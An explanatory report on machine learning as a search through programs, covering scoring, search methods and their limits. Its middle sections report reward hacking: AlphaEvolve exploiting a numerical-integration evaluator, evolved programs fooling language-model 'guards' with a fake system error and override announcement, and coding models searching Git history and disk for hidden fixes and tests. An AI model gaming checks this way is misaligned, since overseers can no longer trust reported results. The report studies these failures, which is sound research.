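# AI training as a search through possible programs, and why the search is hard

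## What it means to find an AI by searching through programs

In traditional software, a programmer decides what the computer should do in each case and writes the instructions. Developers of modern AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots or the networks that recognise faces in photographs, instead define a very large collection of possible programs and a numerical score for how well a program does the job. They then run an automatic procedure, called training, that searches the collection for a program with a good score. Nobody writes the resulting program, and for the most part nobody can read it.

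In this report, a program is any definite procedure that turns inputs into outputs, whether it exists as typed code or as a long list of numbers. A program's function is its input-output behaviour, and different programs can have the same function. For example, one program could add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another could calculate n(n+1)/2. Both have the same function, but the second is much faster for large n.

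### The four parts of a search

A search of this kind needs four things. The first is a space of programs, the set of all programs the search could in principle return. The second is a score, a number that ranks programs against each other. The third is a source of guidance about where better programs lie, such as a fixed collection of examples or a record of what happened when earlier candidates played a game. The fourth is a method of moving from one candidate to the next, since there are usually far too many to try one by one.

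*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a textbook chapter by Tom Mitchell (1997), illustrates this kind of search with a small example: predicting on which days a man called Aldo will enjoy his water sport. Six facts describe a day. The sky has three possible values, and the air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast have two each, which makes 96 possible days. A candidate program is a rule that, for each fact, requires a particular value, accepts any value or accepts none. A rule's score is the number of example days it classifies correctly, and four days with known answers guide the search.

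The search starts from a rule that rejects every day, and loosens it only as far as each enjoyable day requires. Aldo enjoyed the first day, which was sunny and warm with normal humidity, strong wind, warm water and an unchanging forecast, so the rule becomes that description. He also enjoyed the second day, which differed only in its humidity, so the search drops humidity from the rule. He did not enjoy the third day, which was rainy and cold, but the rule already rejects it, so nothing changes. He enjoyed the fourth day, which had cool water and a changing forecast, so the search drops the water and forecast conditions and ends with the rule "sunny, warm and windy".

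There are 5,120 ways to write such a rule, but they compute only 973 distinct functions, because all the rules that accept no value for some fact reject every day and so compute the same function. There are 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, ways to answer yes or no on 96 days. By choosing this way to write rules, the designer excludes almost every function before looking at a single day. For example, no rule of this form can express "sunny or windy."

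Even among the 973, six rules fit all four days. They include plain "sunny" and plain "warm", and the search returned the narrowest of the six only because of how it moves through the possible rules. *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, a university course (Solar-Lezama, 2018), separates the challenge of finding a program that matches the observations from that of knowing it is the intended program. In the course's illustration, a user wants the factorial function and offers one example, that 6 should give 720. A program that multiplies its input by 120 also fits, as does one that ignores its input and prints 720.

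### How a list of numbers can be a program

It is easy to see that Aldo's rule is a program. With a neural network it takes a little more work. A network takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, replaces anything negative with zero, and repeats this through many layers. Here is a tiny one. It takes two bits, x and y, and computes two intermediate values:

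a = max(0, x + y)

b = max(0, x + y − 1)

A small neural network can take two bits and output a + w × b, where a is the number of bits that are 1, b is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight. If w is −1, the output is 1 when at least one bit is 1, so the network computes "or". If w is −2, the output is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, so the network computes "exclusive or". Changing this one weight produces a different program, even though the rest of the network stays the same. A large language model has many billions of weights, and each setting of all of them is one program in the space that training searches.

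The weight can also take values in between. At w = −1.5, the network outputs 0.5 when both bits are 1, which is a poor answer for both "or" and "exclusive or". But these intermediate values let us move gradually from one function to the other and measure how the score changes along the way. Typed code rarely allows this, because a half-finished edit to a line of Python usually does not run.

### Karpathy's "Software 2.0"

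Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, named this way of working in *Software 2.0* (2017). He wrote that programmers traditionally pick out one point in program space by writing each line. In the newer approach, they state a goal for the program's behaviour, write a rough skeleton (the network's architecture) that picks out a subset of program space, and use computing power to search that subset. For neural networks, the search covers "a continuous subset of the program space". Gradient descent, which changes all the weights slightly in whatever direction improves the score fastest, can search this subset efficiently, a result Karpathy called somewhat surprising.

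The essay's wording seems to have changed after publication. In the version Boykis (2017) quoted that December, programmers "specify some constraints" on behaviour, with a dataset of input-output pairs as the example. The later version refers to a goal instead and adds winning at Go as another example. This broadens the framing, because nobody can list the correct move for every Go position, and a search for a program that plays Go has to be guided some other way.

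Karpathy also compared training to compiling, the step in which a computer turns human-written source code into something it can run. The dataset and the architecture are the source, and the trained network is the result. The comparison fits how developers work. When a network fails on some rare case, they add examples of that case and train again rather than editing the weights by hand. But the comparison overstates how much the developer controls. A compiler has to preserve what the source code specifies, while a dataset leaves open how the network behaves on every input outside it, just as six rules still fit Aldo's four days.

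He forecast that the method would spread wherever programs are hard to design but easy to evaluate repeatedly. He said this had already happened in image recognition, speech and translation. He also acknowledged that developers would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't, and that networks could fail silently, for instance by absorbing biases from their training data.

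### Turing's version

The idea goes back at least to Turing (1948). *Intelligent machinery*, his report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, described "unorganised" machines and ways of educating them by reward and punishment. In one case he continued the education until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, a computer he had designed. The report was not published in his lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*.

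Turing (1950) argued for learning machines partly because writing an intelligent program by hand would take too much work. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in written conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his rate sixty people would need about fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a simple "child" program and educate it. He didn't expect the first child program to be a good one, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another.

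That makes two searches, one inside the other. The experimenter looks for a good learner, and educating each learner is a search for good behaviour. (Karpathy's essay has the same nesting, since by 2017 researchers had begun to search over network architectures as well as weights.) Turing compared the outer search to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. The experimenter therefore guides the search, in the sense above. Turing wrote that learning, the inner search, may count as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher", and he allowed for criteria other than satisfying a teacher.

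Turing also thought the search should be random, because he expected learning problems to have a great many solutions. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or draw numbers at random. The only answer is 81, so counting finds it on the 31st try, while random drawing takes 149 tries on average. Turing conceded that drawing the same number twice wastes effort, but thought this unimportant when there are several solutions. Counting in order also risks starting with a huge range that contains no solutions.

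*An Analysis of Generalization as a Search Problem* (Mitchell, 1979) classified existing programs that learn from examples by their search strategies. Mitchell used the same idea in the title of a 1982 paper, "Generalization as search". Karpathy added the claim that searching for programs had become a practical way to write software in general.

### Searching for a program and searching for a move

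"Search" has another meaning in AI that is easily confused with this one. A chess program that plans ahead considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies, and so on as far as time allows. It estimates the value of each of the last positions it reaches, then works backwards to find the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Turing and Claude Shannon independently proposed this method. This kind of search selects a single move and starts afresh every turn, whereas training searches through whole programs and produces one that people can run as often as they like.

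Either search can happen without the other. A hand-written chess program plans without having been trained. Training can also produce a network that goes straight from a picture of the board to a move, with no planning procedure supplied by its developers. The program that training found might still do something like planning, but somebody would have to look inside the network's weights to find out. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program Karpathy gave as an example, used both searches. Training found its network, which then guided a look-ahead search during play. The combination is older than AlphaGo Zero, since one early use of Mitchell's methods was to learn the rules that control a problem-solving search.

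### Yes-or-no functions of 20 bits

The spaces searched in real training runs are too large to picture, so it helps to start with a case where we can count the possibilities. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. A yes-or-no function gives one answer for each string. Two examples are "Does the string begin with a 1?" and "Is the number of 1s odd?", which is known as parity. Tossing a coin once for each string and recording the results also defines a function. Since each string can have either answer, there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

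In any language that writes programs as strings of bits, there are 2^100 strings of exactly 100 bits, 2^99 of 99 bits, and so on down to the empty string, for a total of about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of at most 100 bits. Some of them never halt and many duplicate one another, so they compute at most that many functions. Almost no function therefore has a short program. Fewer than one function in 500,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter than the full table of its answers.

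The choice of language affects which functions have short programs. Someone could design a language in which a particular coin-toss table has a one-bit program, but the number of short strings stays the same, so other functions would need longer programs.

There are far fewer programs of at most 100 bits than functions of 20 bits, but still too many to search one by one. A computer that tested a billion programs a second would need about 80 trillion years. Besides computing time, the search needs information. Turing wrote that if rewards and punishments are the only channel between teacher and pupil, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. A teacher who answers only yes or no must answer 1,048,576 times to single out an arbitrary function of 20 bits. If the function has a program of at most 100 bits, 101 well-chosen questions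 would be enough in principle, provided someone could work out which questions to ask.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

People who call training a search through programs may mean either of two things, and one is much bolder than the other.

The weak claim, that training selects a function from a space, is close to true by definition. Even drawing the best straight line through some points selects a function from the space of straight lines. The claim is useful because it leads us to ask what the space was, what the score measured and how the search moved, but we can't predict the answers from it.

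The strong claim is that deep learning (training networks with many layers) finds short algorithms built from reusable parts, in a space that contains practically any efficient computation. The parity of 20 bits shows how this differs from the weak claim. One program for computing it is a table with 1,048,576 entries. Another starts with the first bit and combines its running answer with each of the other nineteen in turn, repeating the "exclusive or" computed by the small network above. Both programs compute the same function, so the weak claim fits either equally well. If the strong claim is right, training should tend to find something like the second program.

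This matters for generalization, which means performing well on inputs that played no part in the search. Suppose a developer has the right answers for 1,000 of the strings. Then 2^1,047,576 functions agree with every example, and exactly half of them answer yes on any other given string. A search that picked among these functions with equal probability would do no better than a coin toss on new strings. Trained networks often do far better, so something in the space or in the search must favour some of the fitting functions over others. The strong claim is one proposed explanation, but it is puzzling because the usual score has no term for program length. Researchers have found clean algorithms inside a few small networks, so this can happen, but those cases don't show how often it does.

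The strong claim is that ordinary networks, which are smooth throughout, already contain algorithms. Some writers use "program" so narrowly that this claim would look premature. *The future of deep learning*, an article on the blog of the deep-learning software library Keras, describes program-like models as still to come. These models would combine pattern recognition with explicit reasoning, search and memory, and most would not be smooth enough as a whole for the usual way of adjusting weights.

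### The quarrel over "program synthesis"

Advocates of the strong claim have called it "program synthesis", but specialists have objected that the phrase already has another meaning. In computer science it usually refers to practical techniques for generating programs from specifications, examples or existing code, often with logical solvers or random sampling, in spaces that the designer has carefully constrained. For example, one toy language in Solar-Lezama's course supports recursion and the sorting, joining and slicing of lists, but little else. Given the numbers 1 to 8 as input and the same numbers reversed as output, a synthesizer can simply take the shortest program that fits, and that program reverses any list correctly. In Python, infinitely many programs would fit that one example. Specialists say "program induction" is the established term for the idea that learning means inferring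 programs from data.

Advocates of "synthesis" reply that "induction" suggests predicting a sequence, which poorly describes systems that learn by acting. They add that gradient descent seems to build a program up gradually, and "synthesis" conveys that better. The specialists answer that trying programs one after another is also a standard synthesis technique (it comes first in Solar-Lezama's list), so the word does not distinguish gradual building from that kind of search.

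The specialists are right about usage, and a reader who comes to the strong claim with the usual meaning in mind will misread it. But the claim can be restated in terms of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal from the 1960s that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can do this exactly, and the strong claim is that deep learning does something similar with a feasible amount of computation. At least some synthesis specialists consider this version nearly obvious, since they find it hard to see what else a successful network could be doing. They would expect fairly simple programs rather than the simplest, with some modular structure and a lot of messy coupling, much as in living things. The advocates answer that the claim isn't obvious to everyone, because many people in machine learning still regard a trained network as a flexible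 curve whose weights mean nothing in particular.

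## Turning a goal and an environment into a score

A search compares programs by a number, so somebody first has to turn the goal into one. "Predict when Aldo will enjoy his water sport" isn't a number, and a rule may be right on some days and wrong on others. The usual answer is to average. Suppose the environment produces situation x with probability P(x), and s(p, x) measures how well program p does in that situation. The expected score of p is

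S(p) = the sum, over all situations x, of P(x) × s(p, x)

Common situations therefore count for more than rare ones. If nine days in ten are sunny, a rule that is right on every sunny day and wrong on every other day has an expected score of 0.9. Someone who mainly cares about the other days would find this rule useless and would have to give those days more weight in the score.

### Average loss

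Developers rarely know P(x), and they can't go through every situation anyway. With static data, the average over the examples stands in for the expected score. If there are n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ, the average loss is

L(p) = (1/n) × the sum, over all examples i, of ℓ(p(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the program's answer is from the right one, so lower is better.

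The choice of ℓ affects how easily a search can find the right weights. For example, if the goal is "exclusive or", the small network with one adjustable weight w is right on three of the four inputs whatever w is. When both bits are 1, it outputs 2 + w, and the right answer is 0. If ℓ is the squared difference, the average loss is (2 + w)²/4, which falls from 0.25 at w = −1 to 0.0625 at w = −1.5 and 0 at w = −2. If ℓ instead counts every inexact answer as one error, the average loss is 0.25 at every weight except exactly −2. A search that changes w a little at a time can follow the squared difference down to the answer, but it can't follow the error count, which stays the same as w gets closer to −2.

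### Expected total reward

A program that plays a game or operates a computer affects its own later situations, so nobody can collect them all beforehand. In this case the environment gives a reward after each action, and the score is the expected total:

V(p) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, and E means the average over all chance outcomes. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a simple example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In each round, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one lands heads half the time, so always guessing one earns an average of $50 over 100 rounds. Always guessing zero earns an average of $25, because both coins land tails only a quarter of the time.

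Scoring a program by adding up its rewards requires deciding how much early rewards should count relative to late ones. Legg and Hutter compare a program that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores, then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but from round 641 onwards the explorer is ahead. A standard method multiplies each reward by a discount factor once for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward 100 rounds away keeps less than 1% of its value, and the explorer's weighted average is about 0.21, against the other program's 0.9. With a factor of 0.999, the explorer's weighted average rises to 0.94, above the other program's 0.9. The choice of factor therefore determines which program scores higher, even though both behave the same way in each case.

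### Legg and Hutter's measure

So far we have considered one environment at a time. Legg and Hutter wanted to score general performance, which they define informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, the environment defines the goal through the rewards it sends. The program's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, whether that takes winning a game or solving a puzzle. Specifying an environment is therefore enough to specify a test.

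They include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so a plain average is impossible, and some environments have to count for more than others. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* weights them by simplicity. If K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes environment μ, and V(p, μ) is the expected total reward of p in μ, the measure is

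Υ(p) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(p, μ)

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

No program can compute Υ, because no program can compute K in general. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to go through environments one by one and output the first whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. But this second program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, and it would produce that environment, which is a contradiction. Trying all the shorter programs doesn't help either, since some run forever and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests that a practical test would use a large sample of simulated environments instead.

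The definition itself has also drawn objections. K depends on the programming language, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that someone who chooses the language can make any single environment determine the result to within an arbitrarily small margin. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours programs that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments need a program longer than 100 bits to specify them, yet the result depends almost entirely on those that need 100 bits or fewer.

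I think both objections carry over to ordinary training, where developers choose a finite mix of tasks and how often each one comes up.

A model can get a high average score by doing well on common, easy tasks while failing on rare ones that matter more to its users.

### Near misses and nonsense

A score can be coarse or fine. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle number in order of size, or the average of the middle two if the list has even length. Five tests check that the function returns 3 for [3], 2 for [1, 2, 9] and [9, 1, 2], and 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and [4, 1, 3, 2]. Here is how six programs do under three ways of scoring.

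| Program | Passes all tests? | Tests passed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct median | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Sorts, then takes the middle number (the upper one if there are two) | No | 3 | 1 |
| Averages the whole list | No | 3 | 4 |
| Takes the middle number (the upper-position one if there are two) without sorting | No | 2 | 2 |
| Always answers 2 | No | 2 | 2 |
| Always answers 0 | No | 0 | 12 |

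Under pass-or-fail scoring, the program that sorts and takes the middle number scores no better than the one that always answers 0, although it needs only one more line to be correct. A search that starts among wrong programs therefore gets no guidance until it happens to find a correct one. Rare rewards cause the same problem when a program learns by acting. Counting passed tests separates the sorting program from the one that always answers 0, but it ties the sorting program with the plain average, and using the total error breaks that tie.

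Even on the most fine-grained of the three scores, a program that always answers 2 does as well as one that at least looks at the list. Partial credit can go to programs that bring the search no closer to a correct one, which never happens with a pass-or-fail score.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried 67 mathematical problems on AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch each other. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the team minimized the sum of the squared differences between each pair's axis distance and 2. This worked faster and better than counting the touching pairs. Within two hours the sum was around 10⁻²³, close enough to zero for standard methods to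 turn the result into a proof, whereas an earlier computation had taken months.

In another problem, the loss was the number of convex hexagons among 17 points. AlphaEvolve got it down to one. Mathematicians had already proved that any 17 points with no three in a line contain a convex hexagon, so a loss of zero was impossible, even though one looks close to it.

### Karpathy's conditions

Karpathy returned to the subject in 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. He now thought the best predictor of whether AI can master a task is whether the result can be verified automatically. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can reward any attempt.

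Some mathematics problems are easy to turn into a score. One is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. A computer can quickly measure the distances in an arrangement, discard it if it is bad, and try another. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects problems like this that are hard to solve but that a fixed program can check.

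Much of mathematics concerns infinitely many cases, though, and checking examples doesn't settle those. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. When Georgiev and colleagues studied Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) over finite number systems, another AI system, AlphaProof, formalised a proof in three dimensions. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

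Software tasks are harder to score and reset than they seem. *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which developers take a public code repository as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, give the model a description of the bug, and run tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. The model earns the reward by passing the tests, and it can make many attempts if they run quickly. But passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the fix is correct. Git, the system that stores the code's history, also keeps later versions on disk after someone returns to an earlier one. Unless the developers delete those versions, the environment still contains the real fix.

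It is easy to restart an essay and to produce thousands of attempts, but hard to judge them. A person needs several minutes for each, readers disagree, and no program can check an essay the way it can check the distance between two spheres. A developer could use a language model as the judge, which technically meets the third condition, but the search would then look for essays that the model rates highly, and these may not be good. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), systems like AlphaEvolve have a similar limit and reach only the parts of science that have evaluators, such as algorithms, proofs and code.

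Karpathy's third condition asks for an automated process that rewards attempts, and a process can meet it while rewarding the wrong ones.

### Scoring well without doing the task

The search is guided towards the goal only by the score. If the evaluator overrates some programs, the search moves towards them just as it moves towards good ones, even if no program intends anything. In the median task, a program that only stores the five test lists and their answers gets full marks under all three ways of scoring. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program earns a high reward without completing the intended task. A more thorough search is more likely to find such programs because it tries more candidates.

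Georgiev and colleagues had this trouble with the first problem they attempted. The problem is to find how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, relative to its size, and a proof shows that the answer is at most 0.411. Their evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which typically samples a function at a limited number of points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else would seem to have a large area under it, though the true area is zero. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. The team saw similar loopholes when an evaluator checked only selected points to confirm that a function stayed positive.

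The strangest case was a logic puzzle in which three guards stand before three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. Cheap language models played the guards. The evolved program could ask two yes-or-no questions before it opened a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements.

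AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 in theory. It earned only $83 on average, because the cheap models mishandled questions such as "If I were to ask you whether P is true, would you say yes?" Simpler phrasing raised this to $94. Later programs manipulated the guards instead of solving the puzzle. One earned $103 by claiming that a system error required the guard to answer truthfully. Another earned the full $110 by announcing an override that suspended the guard's personality. This received a perfect score even though it removed the liars from the puzzle.

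Sometimes a score covers less than the goal, but nobody would call the result cheating. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same team asked for a method that works on grids of every size, but tested it only on sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but one of them performed inconsistently on other sizes.

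### Reward hacking in coding models

In the AlphaEvolve cases, the search exploited the evaluator guiding it. A trained model can also carry such habits into new tasks. Gui tested nine coding models on 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, running each model three times on each task, for 540 runs in all. He had removed all later versions of the code and blocked the network, so the models had no existing solution to find. He then read the records of what the models did.

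Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt stalled. They looked for later versions in the history, searched Git's internal storage, or searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. In another, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When the download failed, it worked out a fix from the code.

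Gui gives no overall percentage, but his tables allow a count for the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. This count leaves out one task about a build failure, where looking at installed packages is a normal part of the job. Of the other nine tasks, both MiniMax models made at least one attempt on eight; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash on five; GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo V2.6 Flash on three; and Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 on none. These numbers are small, and the study did not include OpenAI's GPT models. Some of the counted behaviour is also ambiguous, since an engineer might list the installed libraries for good reasons.

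According to Gui, the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. That would explain why they keep looking when there is nothing to find. Claude Opus 4.8's clean record shows that capable models don't have to behave this way. But Gui didn't examine how any of the models were trained, and they might also have learned the habit from human programmers, who often check whether someone has already fixed a bug.

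It can be hard to tell from a record of a model's actions whether it is hacking or just being thorough. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) addresses this by planting shortcuts in text-based games so that a program can detect with certainty when a model uses one. The resulting counts are reliable, but they cover only the planted shortcuts. Some hacking is obvious without this method. For example, Gui cites a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of models that found leaked solutions in a task's metadata and copied a grader's answers.

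### What the remedies cost

The obvious fix is a stricter evaluator, which can be slower. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues had a fast checker that used rounded decimals and let some wrong answers through, and a slow one that used exact fractions. If each check takes ten times as long, the search can test only a tenth as many candidates in the same computer time. A compromise is to use a rough check during the search and a careful one at the end, as the team did for a problem about polynomials. This catches false results, but the time the search spent exploiting the rough check is still lost.

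Researchers can also limit what the search may propose, though a good answer may lie outside the limits. Looking back on the overlap problem, the team said they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width and limited height, a setup that had improved the known bounds on several related problems. For a problem about points and lines, they avoided rounding errors by restricting the points to whole-number coordinates, although some arrangements can't take that form.

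Using several evaluators helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two evaluators each pass one wrong program in 100, and their errors are independent, only one wrong program in 10,000 gets past both. If they share a flaw, as when two language models both accept the same false announcement of a system override, the second evaluator adds little, and a search will tend to find the programs that fool both.

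More checking can open a new loophole. In a guessing game, the team had AlphaEvolve write programs that identify a hidden mathematical function by asking a language model about it. They tested each program on about a hundred functions, so that none could score well by luck or by specialising. This took hundreds of calls to the language model per program, so they could afford only a very cheap model, which sometimes revealed the function in its reply. The best programs got better at making it do so. The team then limited the model's answers to "yes" and "no", which stopped the leak, but the cheap model was often wrong, and this made the score noisy.

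A program can't adapt to hidden tests, because they play no part in its score. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. The researchers measured reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates. Every frontier agent did about as well as possible on the visible tests, but a gap remained, and it was larger for smaller models. Some of that gap could come from ordinary failure to make the features work together, rather than from fitting the program to the visible tests.

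Someone has to write the hidden tests and keep them out of the models' reach, which is harder when models search the disk for them. The tests also become less useful each time developers use the results to choose between programs or adjust the training, because the tests then become part of the score. Eventually the developers need new ones.

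## Choosing a space of programs and a way to move through it

With a score, a developer can tell which of two programs is better, but to find one better than both, the developer has to decide which programs to consider and how to get from one to the next. These decisions depend on each other. In the water-sport example, the search could loosen a rule one condition at a time because every rule in Mitchell's space was a list of six conditions. Nobody can loosen a Python program that way, but Python can express "sunny or windy", which Mitchell's rules can't.

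### What a network has room for

Around 1989, several mathematicians proved the universal approximation theorem for networks with a single layer of intermediate values, or units, between the inputs and the output, like a and b in the small network that computed "or". For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance above zero, a network with enough units has some setting of the weights that keeps its output within that tolerance of the function's value everywhere in the region.

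The theorem doesn't limit how many units "enough" may be. Yes-or-no functions of 20 bits show how large the number can get. For any particular string s, the unit

max(0, number of bits that match s − 19)

outputs 1 if the input is s and 0 for every other string. A developer can therefore build any of these functions by adding one unit for each string whose answer is yes. A typical function answers yes on about half of the 1,048,576 strings, so its network has about half a million units. That is really a table of answers in the form of a network, and each extra input bit doubles its size.

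A cleverer design helps with some functions but not with most. A network with W 16-bit weights has 2^(16W) settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. To cover all 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits, it needs at least 65,536 weights. For black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, the same calculation gives more weights than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Hardly any of those functions would be of use to anyone, though. The useful ones tend to have small circuits. A circuit combines simple gates, such as "and", "or" and "exclusive or", each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Two units are enough for any of these gates. The parity of 20 bits takes 19 "exclusive or" gates, so a network with 38 units can compute it, against half a million for the table. The gates can form a chain, or they can pair the bits off as in a knockout tournament, which takes five rounds.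 (Parity also has a trick of its own. It depends only on how many bits are 1, so a single layer of 20 units can bend the output up and down as that number rises.)

More generally, a program that runs for T steps on inputs of a fixed length corresponds to a circuit with not many more than T gates. So if a fast program can compute a function, a network of moderate size can too, and in this sense the space of networks contains practically any efficient computation.

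A program can be hard to find even when the network is large enough to represent it. If each gate in the parity network has eight adjustable 16-bit numbers, the network has about 10^730 possible settings.

### Trying every program in turn

The most direct method is to try every program, shortest first, until one works. The space of programs needn't be continuous, and the score only has to identify a right answer reliably. But some programs never halt, so a search that waits for each one to finish can get stuck before it reaches one that works.

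A method from 1973, now known as Levin search, avoids this by running all the programs side by side. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it divides the time. A program of length l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of it, so a 10-bit program gets one step in 1,024, and one that never halts wastes only its own share. (To keep the shares from adding up to more than the whole, the language must not allow one program to be the beginning of another.) The search checks every output and stops at the first right one. Suppose some program of length l produces and checks a right answer in t steps. By the time the whole search has taken

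2^l × t

steps, that program has had its t steps, so the search needs no more than this.

Levin's *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* describes this search as trying candidates in order of program length plus the logarithm of running time. One more bit of length delays a program as much as doubling its running time. For example, the search takes about a billion steps to find either a 10-bit program that runs for a million steps or a 20-bit program that runs for a thousand.

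If some program solves every case of a problem quickly, Levin search is guaranteed to solve every case too, even if nobody has thought of that program yet. It takes longer only by a factor of 2^l, where l is the program's length, and this factor is the same however hard the case is.

The factor is enormous for any program of interest. Even at 10^18 programs a second, it would take about 80,000 years to try all the programs of at most 100 bits. That speed is generous, since the largest supercomputers perform only a few times 10^18 basic operations a second. A computer a thousand times as fast could reach programs only about ten bits longer in the same time, which is little more than one typed character.

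Hutter reduced the multiplier to 5 with an algorithm that searches through proofs as well as programs. It runs only programs that it has proved correct and whose running time it can bound. But searching through proofs adds a fixed delay at the start, which grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. If the shortest suitable proof has 1,000 bits, about as much as a line and a half of text, the bound on the delay exceeds 10^300 steps.

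Levin doubts that the factors have to be so large. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove theorems, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He suggests that the brain may use a language that wastes very few bits, though he admits that this is only a feeling. But people start from centuries of recorded mathematics, so they are a doubtful example of search from nothing.

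Past results can shorten the search. Schmidhuber extended Levin's method to a series of tasks in which later programs can reuse solutions to earlier ones. Suppose a sorting routine takes 60 bits to write, and the language gains a 5-bit name for it. Any program that calls the routine becomes 55 bits shorter, and the time needed to find it falls by a factor of 2^55, or about 36 quadrillion. Programs that don't need sorting become slightly longer, since one of the short names is taken. A designer who picks the language by hand makes the same tradeoff, shortening the programs they expect to need and lengthening others. This is how a synthesizer can find programs by enumeration in a toy language for lists, where the program that reverses a list is only a few symbols long.

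### Changing a program and keeping what works

Enumeration treats all wrong programs alike, so in the median task it makes no use of the fact that a program passed three tests out of five. Another approach starts from such a program, changes it at random, and keeps the changed version if it scores better. This saves work if better programs tend to lie near good ones, which depends on how the designer writes programs down and what counts as one change.

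Richard Friedberg tried a version of this in the late 1950s. According to The Harvard Crimson, he ran the tests over a summer at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, where an IBM 704 simulated a simpler computer called "Herman", a "teacher" and a "learner". Each program had 64 instructions. One task was to compute the "and" of two stored bits and put the result in a given place. After each run, the learner credited individual instructions based on whether the program had succeeded, which made instructions from successful programs more likely to appear again in the same position.

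The machine did solve some extremely simple problems, but *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) reported that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. The follow-up study explained that the machine changed only one instruction at a time. If a program fails, nearly all the programs one instruction away from it fail too, so the machine could spend a very long time in a part of the space with no solution, which can't happen to a search that draws a fresh program each time.

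In the follow-up, *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North modified the machine in several ways and compared versions with and without the scoring of individual instructions. The versions with scoring generally did better, and the team concluded that scoring can help a machine learn. Minsky disagreed. By his account, the improved system, which was also given some useful instructions at the start, still did slightly worse than chance. He thought each improvement had worked only by making the steps larger and therefore more random.

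The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because a machine can beat its own unscored version and still lose to random drawing. Minsky had the better argument about what was missing. An instruction's usefulness depends on the others around it. Copying location 7 to location 12, for example, is useful only if something has already put the right value in location 7. A single success or failure for all 64 instructions therefore gives very little information about any one of them. Minsky thought credit should go to groups of instructions that do a job together.

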